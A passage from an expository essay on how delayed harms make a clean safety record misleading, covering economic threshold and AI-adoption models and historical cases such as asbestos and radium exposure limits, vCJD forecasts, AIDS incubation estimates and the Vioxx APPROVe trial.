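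The unknown-threshold approach assumes instead that the catastrophe occurs as soon as Q passes S, as in Kemp's 1976 problem of eating a cake of unknown size. If nothing has happened, every level tried so far must be safe and the legacy is 0. This is the simple inference from an incident record. If it were right, a planner could stop at 0.5 and would be safe for good. With a five-year mean delay, a planner who stops there after the fast rise still faces about a 9 percent chance of catastrophe a year.

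### Less caution or more

It might seem obvious that a larger legacy calls for more caution. Liski and Salanié show that it depends on what the planner can still change. A higher level brings benefits now, and it can do damage in two ways. If the threshold is still ahead, a further rise may trigger the catastrophe. If the threshold is behind, the rise may make the pending catastrophe worse. The condition under which the planner stops raising Q weighs these two costs by the legacy:

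marginal benefit = λ/(λ + r) × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]

Here r is the discount rate, h is the chance per unit of Q that the next small step crosses the threshold if earlier steps did not, D is the damage from a catastrophe at the current level, and D′ is the extra damage if it strikes at a slightly higher level. The factor λ/(λ + r) discounts damage that arrives after the delay.

Liski and Salanié compare two levels, Q_E and Q_D. A planner would stop at Q_E if certain that the threshold was still ahead, and would aim for Q_D if certain that it had already been crossed. Their first theorem covers cases in which Q_E is lower than Q_D and the planner starts below Q_E. In these cases, cutting back does little to reduce the damage, so the main reason for restraint is to avoid triggering the catastrophe. The planner raises Q and settles somewhere between the two levels. The higher the legacy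 at the stopping point, the higher the final level. They call this fatalism, since a planner may as well enjoy the benefits first if the catastrophe is probably coming anyway.

The second theorem covers cases where Q_D is lower because the damage depends strongly on the level at which the catastrophe strikes. A large legacy then makes the planner cut back at first. If years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the planner raises Q again. A planner who had not yet reached Q_E eventually settles there, and one who had already passed it returns to the earlier peak. These long-run levels do not depend on the initial legacy. The theorem assumes that the best path does not make the catastrophe certain.

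Liski and Salanié simulate both cases for a pandemic that could overwhelm the health system. When the planner gives most weight to the economy, it is best to stop at 50 infections with no legacy and at 110 with a legacy of 1. When the planner gives most weight to preventing deaths and starts with 230 infections, the best policy is a complete lockdown, then a gradual return to 230 if the health system does not collapse. A larger legacy lengthens the lockdown.

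Their model of a carbon budget shows how histories alone can change the decision. Each unit emitted brings a benefit u, and each unit in the stock adds v to the loss when the catastrophe occurs. Where the second theorem applies and emissions have already passed Q_E, holding the stock constant is best if

u > π × λ/(λ + r) × v

Otherwise the planner should reduce the stock for a time and later let it return. With a mean delay of five years, a discount rate of 4 percent and a benefit u equal to 0.3 × v, the dividing line is a legacy of 36 percent. In the example with Q at 0.5, the planner should therefore reduce the stock after the fast rise, where the legacy is 44 percent, but hold it steady after the slow rise, where the legacy is 27 percent.

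Fatalism depends on the strong assumption that there is only one catastrophe to trigger. If higher levels could set off further catastrophes, a planner who had probably crossed the first threshold would still have reason to avoid the next. The abstract of an earlier version of the work, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019), links a rapid past rise to caution and less experimentation in total. That version did not present fatalism as its main result. In the 2026 paper, a rapid rise leads to caution only when cutting back can still reduce the damage.

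If an AI model has already crossed the threshold, the developer's ability to limit the harm may depend on how the model was released. A company might limit harm already under way by withdrawing a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Minimum delays, long tails and moving thresholds

Liski and Salanié chose an exponential delay, independent of the threshold, to keep the mathematics tractable. Replacing the exponential term in the survival formula with the chance that a catastrophe is still pending after a given time allows for other delays. The table does this for the histories that end at 0.5. In its third row, this chance after *a* years is (1 + *a*/5)^(−2), which gives many short delays and a few very long ones.

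| Delay | Fast rise | Slow rise | Fast rise, then 5-year halt | Fast rise, then 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 5 years | 44% | 27% | 22% | 1.4% |
| At least 3 years, mean 5 years | 50% | 29% | 17% | Below 0.1% |
| Heavy-tailed, mean 5 years | 40% | 22% | 17% | 3.5% |
| Exponential, mean 50 years | 49% | 47% | 47% | 40% |

With a minimum delay of three years, the record at the end of the fast rise contains no information, and the legacy equals the prior probability of 50 percent. Waiting then becomes more informative than in the exponential case, because few delays last much longer than the minimum. With a heavy-tailed delay, the early years without a catastrophe rule out the many short delays, but the remaining doubt fades slowly. Bringing the legacy below 1 percent after the fast rise takes a halt of about 22 years with the exponential delay and about 44 years with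 the heavy-tailed one, even though both have a mean of five years.

An error in the mean delay matters more than the shape of the delay distribution. If the mean is 50 years instead of five, a 20-year halt still leaves a legacy of 40 percent, and a record without catastrophes cannot be used to correct the error.

The formula for the legacy can handle any of these delays, but the two theorems rely on the exponential one. An exponential delay lets the planner summarise the past in three numbers: the current level, the highest level so far and the survival probability. With other delays, the planner must also keep track of when Q passed each level. Liski and Salanié's delay also does not depend on how far Q goes beyond the threshold. If going further brought the catastrophe sooner, a record without a catastrophe at a high level would be stronger evidence that the lower levels were safe.

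A moving threshold is a more serious problem. Suppose it falls by 0.02 a year, as a model's dangerous level of capability could if attackers kept building better tools around it. The planner can then cross the threshold without raising its level. At the end of the fast rise, the legacy is 49 percent. A halt lowers it to about 36 percent after nine years, but then it rises again, because the falling threshold creates new risk faster than years without a catastrophe reduce the old risk. A threshold that rises, for instance because defences improve, makes further increases safer but does not cancel a catastrophe that earlier levels have triggered.

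### When survival calls for more restraint

Guillouët and Martimort independently developed a closely related model and were presenting early versions of their paper by 2017. The current version, *Acting in the Darkness* (2026), derives the same survival probability and makes the same point about histories. Survival is strong evidence that the threshold is still ahead if most of the rise came early and the level then stayed almost constant, but it is almost no evidence if the rise was recent.

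Their planner has fewer options. The stock can only grow, and once it passes the threshold, a catastrophe that ends all benefits has a constant chance of occurring at each moment. The damage does not depend on the size of the stock, so the planner cannot reduce it. As in Liski and Salanié's first theorem, a planner who thinks the threshold has probably already been crossed has less reason for restraint.

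They illustrate this with a threshold that has a 90 percent chance of being at 0 and is otherwise at 10. The mean delay is one unit of time, and a planner who ignored the risk would add 2 to the stock per unit of time. A planner who knew that the threshold was at 10 would start by adding about 0.59 per unit of time. The uncertain planner starts at 1.85, because the threshold has probably already been crossed. As time passes without a catastrophe, the uncertain planner slows down, and after about 4.9 units of time adds less than the planner who knows the threshold is at 10. By then, the probability that the threshold was at 0 has fallen to about 6 percent.

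Guillouet and Martimort call this the pseudo-learning effect. A planner that has survived so far probably still has something to protect, which makes restraint more worthwhile. A developer who takes a clean record as permission to expand draws the opposite conclusion. The planner speeds up again near the highest possible value of the threshold, because it has almost certainly crossed the threshold by then, although this effect is tiny in their example.

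All of these calculations require knowing the history. In the 2024 version, Guillouet and Martimort considered decision makers who cannot observe past actions. They act cautiously because they remain too optimistic about their ability to delay crossing the threshold, and the welfare loss is minor. In *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) examine authorities that see the current stock but hold biased beliefs. In that case, caps on early actions can improve welfare. A cap could serve a similar purpose for AI, where outsiders often know which models exist but not when their internal use began.

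### Economic models of AI adoption

At least two economic models apply learning about harm to AI adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, an economy can move from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology grows faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after an exponential delay. The probability μ that one is coming therefore falls with time:

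dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and the mean delay is 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is still 8.4 percent. Half of the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. With these values, full adoption under the best policy takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because it also increases the damage from a disaster. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly.

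Disaster in this model arrives after a delay, but its date is the same whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Adoption affects only the damage. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be equally reassuring whether everyone had used AI or nobody had. In Liski and Salanié's terms, μ behaves like the legacy of a single experiment at time zero, to which later adoption adds nothing. A clean record therefore justifies expansion here but restraint in Guillouet and Martimort's model, where further growth could cross a threshold that is still ahead.

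Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This may hold for some cyberattacks, which researchers can study in a laboratory, but it is harder to defend for a harm that appears only after years of ordinary use. Acemoglu and Lensman leave to future work cases in which early adoption increases the risk or helps people learn about it.

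Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. In the first, society adopts AI at a rate x between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x. A clean first period therefore changes the probability of harm from μ to

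μ(1 − x)/(μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

Full adoption reduces this to zero, so a planner who can reverse adoption may want to adopt quickly to learn. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner slows down to keep the option of stopping, while a pessimistic one may still adopt a little to learn.

In Gans's model, harm begins as soon as AI is adopted. Discovering it may take until the end of the second period, but under full adoption the planner always knows by the end of the first whether AI is harmful. His case for fast adoption depends heavily on this timing. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, has a 60 percent chance of being harmful, and causes damage of 2 per period if it is. The planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If that period reveals whether AI is harmful, the planner continues only with harmless AI, which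 adds an expected 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36. Early adoption then has an expected net gain of 0.16.

Now let the harm from the first period be visible in time with probability v only, and leave the other figures unchanged. A planner who adopts fully and continues after a clean first period can expect

−0.2 + 0.9 × (0.6v − 0.2) = 0.54v − 0.38

This is positive only if v exceeds about 70 percent. If everyone adopts at the start and the delay is exponentially distributed, that requires a mean delay shorter than about four fifths of the first period. With a longer delay, the losses from rapid adoption exceed the value of the information, and the planner in this example does better by not adopting at all.

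## Hazards whose long-run outcome is now known: asbestos, radium and BSE

All the calculations so far have had to assume a delay, but for some older hazards enough decades have passed to compare early judgements with what happened. In 1938, American health officials proposed a limit on asbestos dust that turned out to be far too high. An American committee set a limit on radium in the body in 1941, and it has held up well. In the 1990s, British epidemiologists began to forecast deaths from BSE, a cattle disease that had passed to people in beef, and their worst forecasts proved much too pessimistic.

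### The American limit on asbestos dust

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral made of very fine fibres. Inhaling them scars the lungs (asbestosis) and can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) puts the American death toll at 12,000 to 15,000 a year. The country used over 700,000 tons a year in the 1960s and 1970s but imported 343 tons in 2015, so nearly all of today's deaths come from exposure decades ago.

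In 1938 the US Public Health Service published a study of 541 asbestos textile workers. The investigators compared dust levels in the air with the results of medical examinations. They chose a limit of 5 million particles per cubic foot and expected no new cases of asbestosis below it. But most of the workers had been in the industry for less than five years, and only 66 for more than ten. The investigators acknowledged this weakness and called the limit tentative, to serve "until better data are available".

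Even in this short record, three workers had developed asbestosis at dust levels below the limit. Surveys of current workers also tend to miss people who have already left because of illness. In 1936, X-rays of 100 workers whom North Carolina asbestos plants had dismissed as disabled showed moderate or advanced asbestosis in 55. A 1935 study had found X-ray changes in the lungs of 87 percent of textile workers with more than 15 years in the industry. It showed that findings after 15 years of work could be very different from those after five, though it did not show what would happen at lower dust levels.

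Suppose that all 66 of the long-serving workers had stayed below the limit and been healthy. By the rule of three, up to 4.5 percent of such workers could still have developed asbestosis within about ten years. For cancer, the record was far weaker still. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, found that death rates from mesothelioma rise roughly with the third or fourth power of the time since first exposure. Cumulative risk then rises with the fourth or fifth power, which is the Weibull model with k equal to 4 or 5. If we ignore deaths from other causes, the share of the 40-year risk that has appeared by a given year is:

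| Years since first exposure | Share of the 40-year mesothelioma risk that has appeared |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003–0.02% |
| 10 | 0.1–0.4% |
| 20 | 3–6% |
| 30 | 24–32% |

For each mesothelioma death in the first ten years after first exposure, about 250 to 1,000 more would follow over the next 30. If every asbestos worker in America in 1938 had been a recent recruit, an investigator could have examined them all and found almost no mesothelioma.

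A wartime study then seemed to confirm the limit. The US Navy and the US Maritime Commission examined workers at four naval shipyards and found three cases of asbestosis among the pipe coverers, who wrapped ships' pipes in asbestos. The investigators estimated that all three had worked in dust above 5 million particles per cubic foot, and concluded that pipe covering was safe below that level. But the great majority of the workers had less than five years of exposure, so the study was unlikely to detect asbestosis with a longer latency, as Lemen and Landrigan note.

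By 1942 seven states had adopted the limit. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body that recommends workplace limits, followed in 1946 and did not recommend a lower one until 1968. By then, researchers had followed 632 American insulators, whose work was similar to that of the pipe coverers. Forty-five had died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 6.6, and another 16 had died of asbestosis or mesothelioma. Without dust measurements for each man, nobody could say how much of this harm came from work below the limit, but the trade as practised was plainly unsafe.

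### The Rochdale factory

A factory in Rochdale, in northern England, provides a longer record of the same group of workers. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked there for at least 20 years in areas where they were likely to inhale asbestos. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, 11 had died of lung cancer, when 0.8 deaths were expected. These men had started work before Britain's first asbestos regulations took effect in 1932. The factory had since reduced its dust, so the question was whether the new level was low enough.

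Knox, Holmes and colleagues (1968), including Doll, took up that question in *Mortality from Lung Cancer and Other Causes among Workers*. *Summary of asbestos cohort study design characteristics* lists 658 men and 220 women with more than ten years of exposure for this study, with follow-up to 1966. The researchers found little evidence of increased mortality among workers who had entered the factory after the regulations. They drew no firm conclusion, because they expected asbestos to cause little cancer in the first 20 years. By 1966, follow-up was 33 years for a worker who had started in 1933 but only 16 for one who had started in 1950.

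*A mortality study among workers in an English asbestos factory* (Peto, Doll and colleagues, 1977) extended the follow-up by 8.5 years. Among 963 workers first exposed in 1933 or later, 31 had died of lung cancer, against 19.3 expected. If the workers had faced only the normal risk, the chance of at least 31 deaths would have been less than 1 percent. Non-malignant respiratory disease killed 35, against 25 expected. Another five died of mesothelioma, which is very rare in people who have never worked with asbestos. The effect was much smaller than among workers who started before 1933, so the regulations probably helped, but they did not make the factory safe.

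The apparent safety in 1968 was due partly to small numbers and partly to delay. Suppose six lung cancer deaths would have been expected among the newer workers by some earlier date at the normal risk, and asbestos had already raised that risk by 60 percent. A statistician using the usual 5 percent test would have needed at least 11 deaths to detect the increase, and the chance of seeing that many would have been only 37 percent. A larger group of workers would have solved this problem, but cancers that had not yet developed could be counted only later.

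*Colorectal Cancer and Asbestos Exposure* describes a 1985 report that continued the follow-up, covering 3,639 Rochdale workers until June 1983. Even this much larger study left some questions open. Among the women first employed between 1933 and 1949, three had died of colorectal cancer, against 1.58 expected, too few deaths to show whether asbestos was responsible.

### The British standard

In 1968 the British Occupational Hygiene Society used medical and dust records from the Rochdale factory to propose a limit of 2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air. The 1969 Asbestos Regulations adopted this limit, and Sweden and several other countries later followed. *Asbestos and disease* explains the calculation. The standard-setters estimated that a cumulative dose of 100 fibre-years, meaning the concentration of fibres multiplied by the years of exposure, would cause asbestosis in 1 percent of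 workers. Over a working life of 50 years, that gives

100 / 50 = 2 fibres per cubic centimetre

The calculation covered asbestosis but not cancer. Critics objected at the time that the limit might not protect workers against cancer, and a 1970 review called for safer limits based on information already available. The standard appeared while the factory's own researchers still thought it too early to judge the cancer risk.

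The estimate for asbestosis was also too optimistic. Berry, Gilson and colleagues (1979), in *Asbestosis*, followed 379 men who had worked at an asbestos textile factory for at least ten years. They compared dust levels with early signs such as crackling sounds in the lungs, and with certified disease, X-rays and lung function. They estimated that the concentration that would keep asbestosis rare over a working life was between 0.3 and 1.1 fibres per cubic centimetre. The limit of 2 was therefore about two to seven times too high, even for the disease it was meant to prevent.

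The old American limit was higher still. When the American hygienists revised it in 1968, they treated 2 million particles per cubic foot as equivalent to 12 fibres per cubic centimetre. By that conversion, the old limit of 5 million particles allowed about 30 fibres. At that level, a worker would have taken a little over three years to receive 100 fibre-years, the dose that the British standard associated with a 1 percent risk of asbestosis. The conversion is approximate, because the number of fibres among the particles varies with the work and the material, but the gap between the American limit and the British standard is too large to be explained by that variation.

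### The radium limit

From the First World War onwards, manufacturers used paint that glowed because it contained radium on watch faces and instrument dials. Until about 1926, American dial painters, most of them young women, shaped their brushes with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time. Radium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body stores some of it in bone, where it continues to give off radiation.

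At high doses, radium caused harm quickly. Harrison Martland, a medical examiner in New Jersey, recorded 13 early deaths between 1922 and 1928, most of them four to six years after the victims had stopped working with radium. The victims had anaemia and decay of the jawbone. Bone cancers appeared somewhat later. Loutit (1970), in *Malignancy from Radium*, explains that by 1941 the authorities knew of cancer deaths in people who had about 1 microgram of radium in their bodies when they died. They set the limit at a tenth of that, 0.1 micrograms.

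Setting such a low limit required better instruments than investigators had ten years earlier. In a Public Health Service survey from 1929 and 1930, a single gamma-ray measurement had a probable error of 0.3 micrograms, three times the later limit (Coursey 2022, *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*). In the 1930s the physicist Robley Evans developed methods for detecting much smaller amounts. He built the first whole-body counter and worked out how to relate the radium in a living person to the radon in their breath.

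Evans was one of the nine men who drew up the radium limit. Coursey reports that they chose a level they would have been comfortable with for their own wives and daughters, but left this reasoning out of the published guidance. The limit thus combined a measured body burden at which people had died, a safety factor of about ten and a personal judgement about acceptable risk.

The committee also had a longer record than the asbestos investigators. Albin von Sochocky had produced the luminous paint commercially in 1913, so by 1941 a few workers could have been first exposed nearly 30 years earlier. Lip-pointing had largely stopped by 1926, so most of the women who swallowed paint this way had started at least 15 years before 1941. That was long enough to observe many cancers at high doses, but shorter than a lifetime.

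Loutit reviewed the evidence in 1969 and judged the limit still acceptable. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 496 people and found 37 tumours attributable to radium, 28 in bone and 9 in tissue next to it. A group in Chicago had recorded one possible tumour at a burden of about 0.17 micrograms, though some pathologists doubted that it was cancer. Without that case, the Chicago data were consistent with a threshold of about 0.5 micrograms. The lowest known harmful burden was now about five times the limit, down from about ten times.

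The evidence that the limit held is weaker than it may seem, because few people with radium burdens below it were available for study. One series included 264 women, measured about 36 years after exposure. One microcurie of radium is approximately one microgram.

| Radium remaining in the body (microcuries) | Women | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 23 | 0 |
| 0.001–0.01 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 102 | 0 |
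| 0.1–1 | 62 | 3 |
| 1–10 | 41 | 14 |

None of the 161 women below 0.1 microcuries had developed cancer. The rule of three puts the upper bound on their risk over those 36 years at 1.9 percent. That is reassuring compared with 14 cancers among the 41 most heavily exposed women, but it does not show that the risk was zero. If risk were proportional to the amount of radium, the 102 women in the group just below the one with three cancers would have had about 0.5 cancers between them, because their median burden was a tenth as large. The chance of seeing none would have been about 61 percent. A threshold would explain why the lower groups had no cancers, but they would probably have had none without a threshold too.

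### Evans's practical threshold

Evans argued that radium has a "practical threshold". Tumours tended to appear later in people with less radium in their bones. If the delay keeps growing as the dose falls, then at a low enough dose it will exceed the time a person has left to live. Radium might still be able to cause cancer at that dose, but people would die of something else first.

If the typical delay were ten years at 10 micrograms and doubled with every tenfold reduction in the dose, it would be 20 years at 1 microgram, 40 at 0.1 and 80 at 0.01. A woman who began painting dials at 20 would reach the typical delay at age 60 if she had 0.1 micrograms in her body, but would have to live to 100 if she had 0.01.

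This threshold would be sharp only if delays varied little between people. If the median delay is 80 years and individual delays follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, about 28 percent of the tumours would appear within 60 years. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the figure would be about 7 percent. Some people can therefore be harmed within their lifetimes even if the median delay is longer than a lifetime.

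Evans's group also found that the number of tumours rose much more steeply than in proportion to dose. Loutit accepted an effective threshold for practical purposes but was not convinced that the data ruled out a proportional relationship. The American surveys had covered only about 700 people, with some bias in how they entered the studies, and those with the highest burdens had died early, so they were hard to compare with the rest. He thought a proper analysis would probably have to wait until everyone in the study had died. He also warned against looking only for bone tumours. The Chicago group had reported unexpectedly many deaths from cancers of the lung and nervous system, though this needed confirmation, and Loutit suspected that earlier researchers had overlooked damage to the bone marrow.

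Later researchers still disagreed about the practical threshold. Rowland (1994), in *Radium in Humans*, found that the timing of bone sarcomas did not support it. *A Practical Threshold Dose for Bone Tumors* defended it and praised the dial-painter research for matching each person's radiation dose to the outcome. Rowland's finding matters because the argument for a practical threshold requires tumours to take longer to appear at lower doses. If low doses make tumours rarer but not slower to appear, their absence in a small group shows only that they are rare, and a larger group might have some.

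Even if Evans was right, his argument depends on people having limited lifespans. It does not apply to harm that builds up in a population, an institution or a body of software, because these have no such limit.

### Why one limit failed and the other held

The clearest difference between the two limits is how each was derived from the evidence of harm. The radium committee started from a dose that had killed people and set its limit well below it. The asbestos investigators looked for a dust level below which they had seen little disease and made that the limit, with no margin. Their method depended much more on the record being complete. If later cases showed that a somewhat lower dose was harmful, the radium limit could still be safe, but the asbestos limit would be too high.

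A large safety margin might also have made the asbestos limit adequate. In 1956 Herbert Stokinger of the Public Health Service, a member of the committee that recommended workplace limits, called such limits "nothing but educated guesses" and suggested an extra safety factor of 100 to 500 for substances that cause cancer. Dividing 30 fibres per cubic centimetre by that factor gives 0.06 to 0.3, a range that includes the American workplace limit of 0.1 in force since 1994.

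It is harder to say how much short follow-up contributed to the failure, because the investigators also measured exposure poorly and the industry had an interest in a lenient limit. These problems would have had different effects.

Short follow-up would have misled even honest investigators with perfect instruments. After five years, workers who would later develop mesothelioma would have looked just like those who would not. The radium researchers could have made the same mistake. In the 1929–30 survey, people who had started after 1 January 1927 already had up to 3.5 micrograms of radium in their bodies, but they had been exposed for about three years at most, so few could yet have developed bone cancer. If the researchers had based a limit on the highest burden at which these recent recruits seemed well, it could have been several times the burden that later proved fatal. The older painters,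 who had been ill for years, made that mistake much less likely.

Poor measurement is a separate problem, and waiting does not correct it. The asbestos investigators counted all dust particles, although the fibres cause the disease, and a measurement taken on one day is weak evidence of what was in the air ten years earlier. Knox and colleagues noted that technicians at Rochdale had used several methods since 1951 whose results were not directly comparable. Even with a complete list of deaths, researchers would have struggled to say what concentration had caused them. Radium, by contrast, remains in the skeleton, so researchers could measure the dose long after the exposure had ended. When doctors exhumed the dial painter Amelia Maggia in 1927, five years after her death, they found 48.4 micrograms in her body, nearly 500 times the later limit.

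Neither problem fully explains why the asbestos limit stayed unchanged for 30 years. From 1938 until Doll's report in 1955, its defenders could say that nobody had firm statistics on cancer, although doctors had reported lung cancers in workers with asbestosis since the mid-1930s. The pathologist Wilhelm Hueper had reported that these cancers usually occurred 14 to 20 years after first exposure. That delay alone should have shown that a record of mostly less than five years could not settle the question. After 1955 the limit stayed in place for another 13 years. Lemen and Landrigan put much of the blame on Stokinger, who headed the committee on workplace limits from 1962 and, by their account, abandoned his earlier caution and ignored the evidence that asbestos caused cancer.

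Commercial interests were also involved at Rochdale, where Knox was medical officer for the factory's owner, Turner & Newall. He and his co-authors still acknowledged that the follow-up was too short, and in this case later deaths made it possible to check their work.

But the radium industry had also resisted. In April 1928, consultants and a vice president of the US Radium Corporation tested five dial painters who were suing the company and reported no radium in any of them. When the company arranged further tests that November, the physicist Gioacchino Failla found that all five women were radioactive. The committee that set the 1941 limit still included industry representatives. Industry influence was present in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain why only one limit failed. It probably did more damage with asbestos because the disease was slow and past exposure was hard to measure,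 which made a company's claims harder to disprove.

### Forecasting deaths from BSE

An incomplete record can also make a hazard seem much worse than it is. In 1996, British doctors identified variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with BSE. Large numbers of people had eaten contaminated beef, with exposure peaking around 1989. The cases that had appeared by 1996 might have been most of those that would ever occur or only the first of a very large number, depending on the incubation period, the time between infection and illness.

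In 2000 Ghani and colleagues calculated that the deaths so far from vCJD, the human disease linked to BSE, were compatible with an eventual total between 63 and 136,000. The range was so wide because a few infections with a short incubation period can produce the same number of early deaths as many infections with a long one. A short series of deaths, like an empty record, therefore could not show whether harm was rare or just slow to appear.

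Later data show how sensitive the total is to the incubation period. Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, fitted a lognormal incubation period with a mean of 12.06 years and a standard deviation of 3.41. They count 56 cases up to the end of 1999 in the genetic group that accounts for nearly all cases. Suppose that everyone caught the disease in the middle of 1989, and that the standard deviation is always the same fraction of the mean. The 56 cases then imply the following totals:

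| Mean incubation period | Share of cases visible by the end of 1999 | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 12.06 years | 36% | About 160 |
| 20 years | 1.4% | About 3,900 |
| 30 years | 0.013% | About 420,000 |

The timing of the cases narrows this range somewhat. If the incubation period had a mean of 30 years and this spread, annual cases would have been more than tripling every year in 1999, which did not happen. But a long incubation period that varied more between people would have produced a slower rise, and forecasters could not rule that out with so few cases a year.

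Researchers studying vCJD also had to allow for cases that had occurred but were not yet in the data. *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young* started with 137 cases reported by June 2003. Because reports could take up to 18 months to arrive, the researchers kept only the 129 cases with onset before November 2001, so that missing recent cases would not look like a decline.

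The UK epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease peaked in 2000. By 2025 the UK had recorded 178 cases, the most recent in a patient who died in 2016. That total is close to the lowest forecasts, although uncertainty remained long after the peak. *Blood Transfusion and Spread of Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease*, a 2007 modelling paper, assumed a mean incubation period of 16 years and also tested a much longer one. In *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) counted 167 deaths up to the end of 2009. Their median forecast was 390 further cases, with a 95 percent interval of 84 to 3,000, but only about 11 have followed so far.

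Tissue surveys were one reason for the high forecast. One survey had found abnormal prion protein, the suspected sign of infection, in three of 11,246 appendix samples. Later surveys put the rate at about one in 2,000 to 4,000, or 15,000 to 30,000 people in a population of 60 million. A second wave was likely if many of them fell ill or infected others through blood donations. Investigators have since found the same protein in samples taken before 1980, when nobody had documented BSE, and in people born after 1996, when strict controls on beef were in place. The protein may therefore be a poor guide to how many people will fall ill.

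Nobody can yet rule out further cases of variant CJD, the human form of BSE, because genes affect susceptibility. With one confirmed exception, every genotyped patient with a definite diagnosis belonged to the roughly 40 percent of people who have two copies of one version of the prion protein gene. The exception died in 2016, more than 25 years after the likely exposure. In related diseases, some people with the less susceptible genotypes have fallen ill only after 40 or 50 years. The cases so far are therefore weak evidence about the other 60 percent of the population, just as one AI model's record would be weak evidence about a different model.

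Roberts and colleagues try many combinations of susceptibility and incubation period for these genotypes, giving more weight to those that make exactly one case by 2016 more likely. On average they expect 2.7 further cases, with a 48 percent chance of none. Replacing the lognormal distribution with a heavier-tailed one raises the average to 6.6. If doctors have also missed four earlier cases, it rises to 17.9.

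The worst-case projection assumes high susceptibility and a mean incubation period of about 45 years, and predicts 65 further cases with a peak in the 2030s. It also predicts five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, but surveillance had found none by September 2025. A pessimistic hypothesis that makes near-term predictions is useful because, if the predicted cases do not appear, it becomes less plausible well before the peak it forecasts.

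Two findings give some reason for caution about these numbers. Roberts and colleagues fitted their model to cases up to 2006, six years after the peak, when the record was nearly complete. The model predicted 6.8 cases in the most susceptible group from 2007 to 2023, but there were 18. Surveillance has also weakened. Only an examination of brain tissue can confirm the diagnosis, and the share of suspected cases that receive an autopsy has fallen from 70–80 percent to below 10 percent. Late cases may also look like the ordinary form of the disease, as the 2016 case did. A recent year with no recorded cases is therefore less informative than one in the early 2000s.

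### AIDS and the value of measuring the delay separately

Epidemiologists who forecast AIDS cases in the 1980s faced a similarly long incubation period, but they could measure it without relying on the epidemic curve. Some patients had caught HIV from a blood transfusion on a known date. Some gay men had given blood for earlier hepatitis research, and tests on the stored samples showed roughly when each man was infected. By following these groups, researchers learned that about half of people with untreated HIV developed AIDS within about ten years.

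Once the incubation period was known, forecasters could estimate which pattern of past infections best explained the AIDS cases already reported, then use that pattern to predict future cases. This method, called back-calculation, gave usable forecasts for a few years ahead because most of the people who would fall ill in that time already had the virus. It was much less reliable for recent infections, few of which had yet caused illness, and forecasters had to revise the incubation period once treatment began to lengthen it.

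There was no comparable group for vCJD. Almost everyone in Britain had eaten beef, and nobody could tell which meal had infected a patient. The date of infection was known for cases caused by blood transfusion, but there were only three, too few to estimate the range of delays. Infection through blood may also develop faster than infection through food.

Even a separate measurement can be wrong if researchers make it too early. The first estimates from transfusion patients, which had wide uncertainty, put the average incubation period of AIDS at four or five years because people with long delays had not yet fallen ill. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten years. Among patients who fall ill within five years of infection, the average delay is 2.3 years, less than a quarter of the true mean. To avoid underestimating the delay, researchers also have to include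 infected people who are still well and treat their delays as censored.

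## Trials and follow-up studies: risk that changes with length of use

The Rochdale researchers could tell that asbestos workers were dying too often only by comparing them with the general population, which differs from factory workers in many ways. A randomised trial makes a better comparison. Chance decides who uses the product, so the two groups should start with similar risks, and a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the product. A control group can therefore reveal harms that look like ordinary misfortune. But it does not shorten latency. If a harm takes 18 months to appear, the two groups will still look the same after a year.

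### The APPROVe trial

The drug company Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe its effects on the heart and blood vessels in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. The data came from APPROVe, a trial that Merck funded to test whether three years of rofecoxib would stop polyps from returning in the large bowel.

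The trial enrolled 2,586 people, with an average age of 59, at 108 centres in 29 countries. Of these, 1,287 were randomly assigned to take 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to take an identical-looking placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Outside committees, also unaware of the assignments, decided which reported events were caused by blood clots. The confirmed events were mainly heart attacks and strokes.

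The committees confirmed such events in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug.

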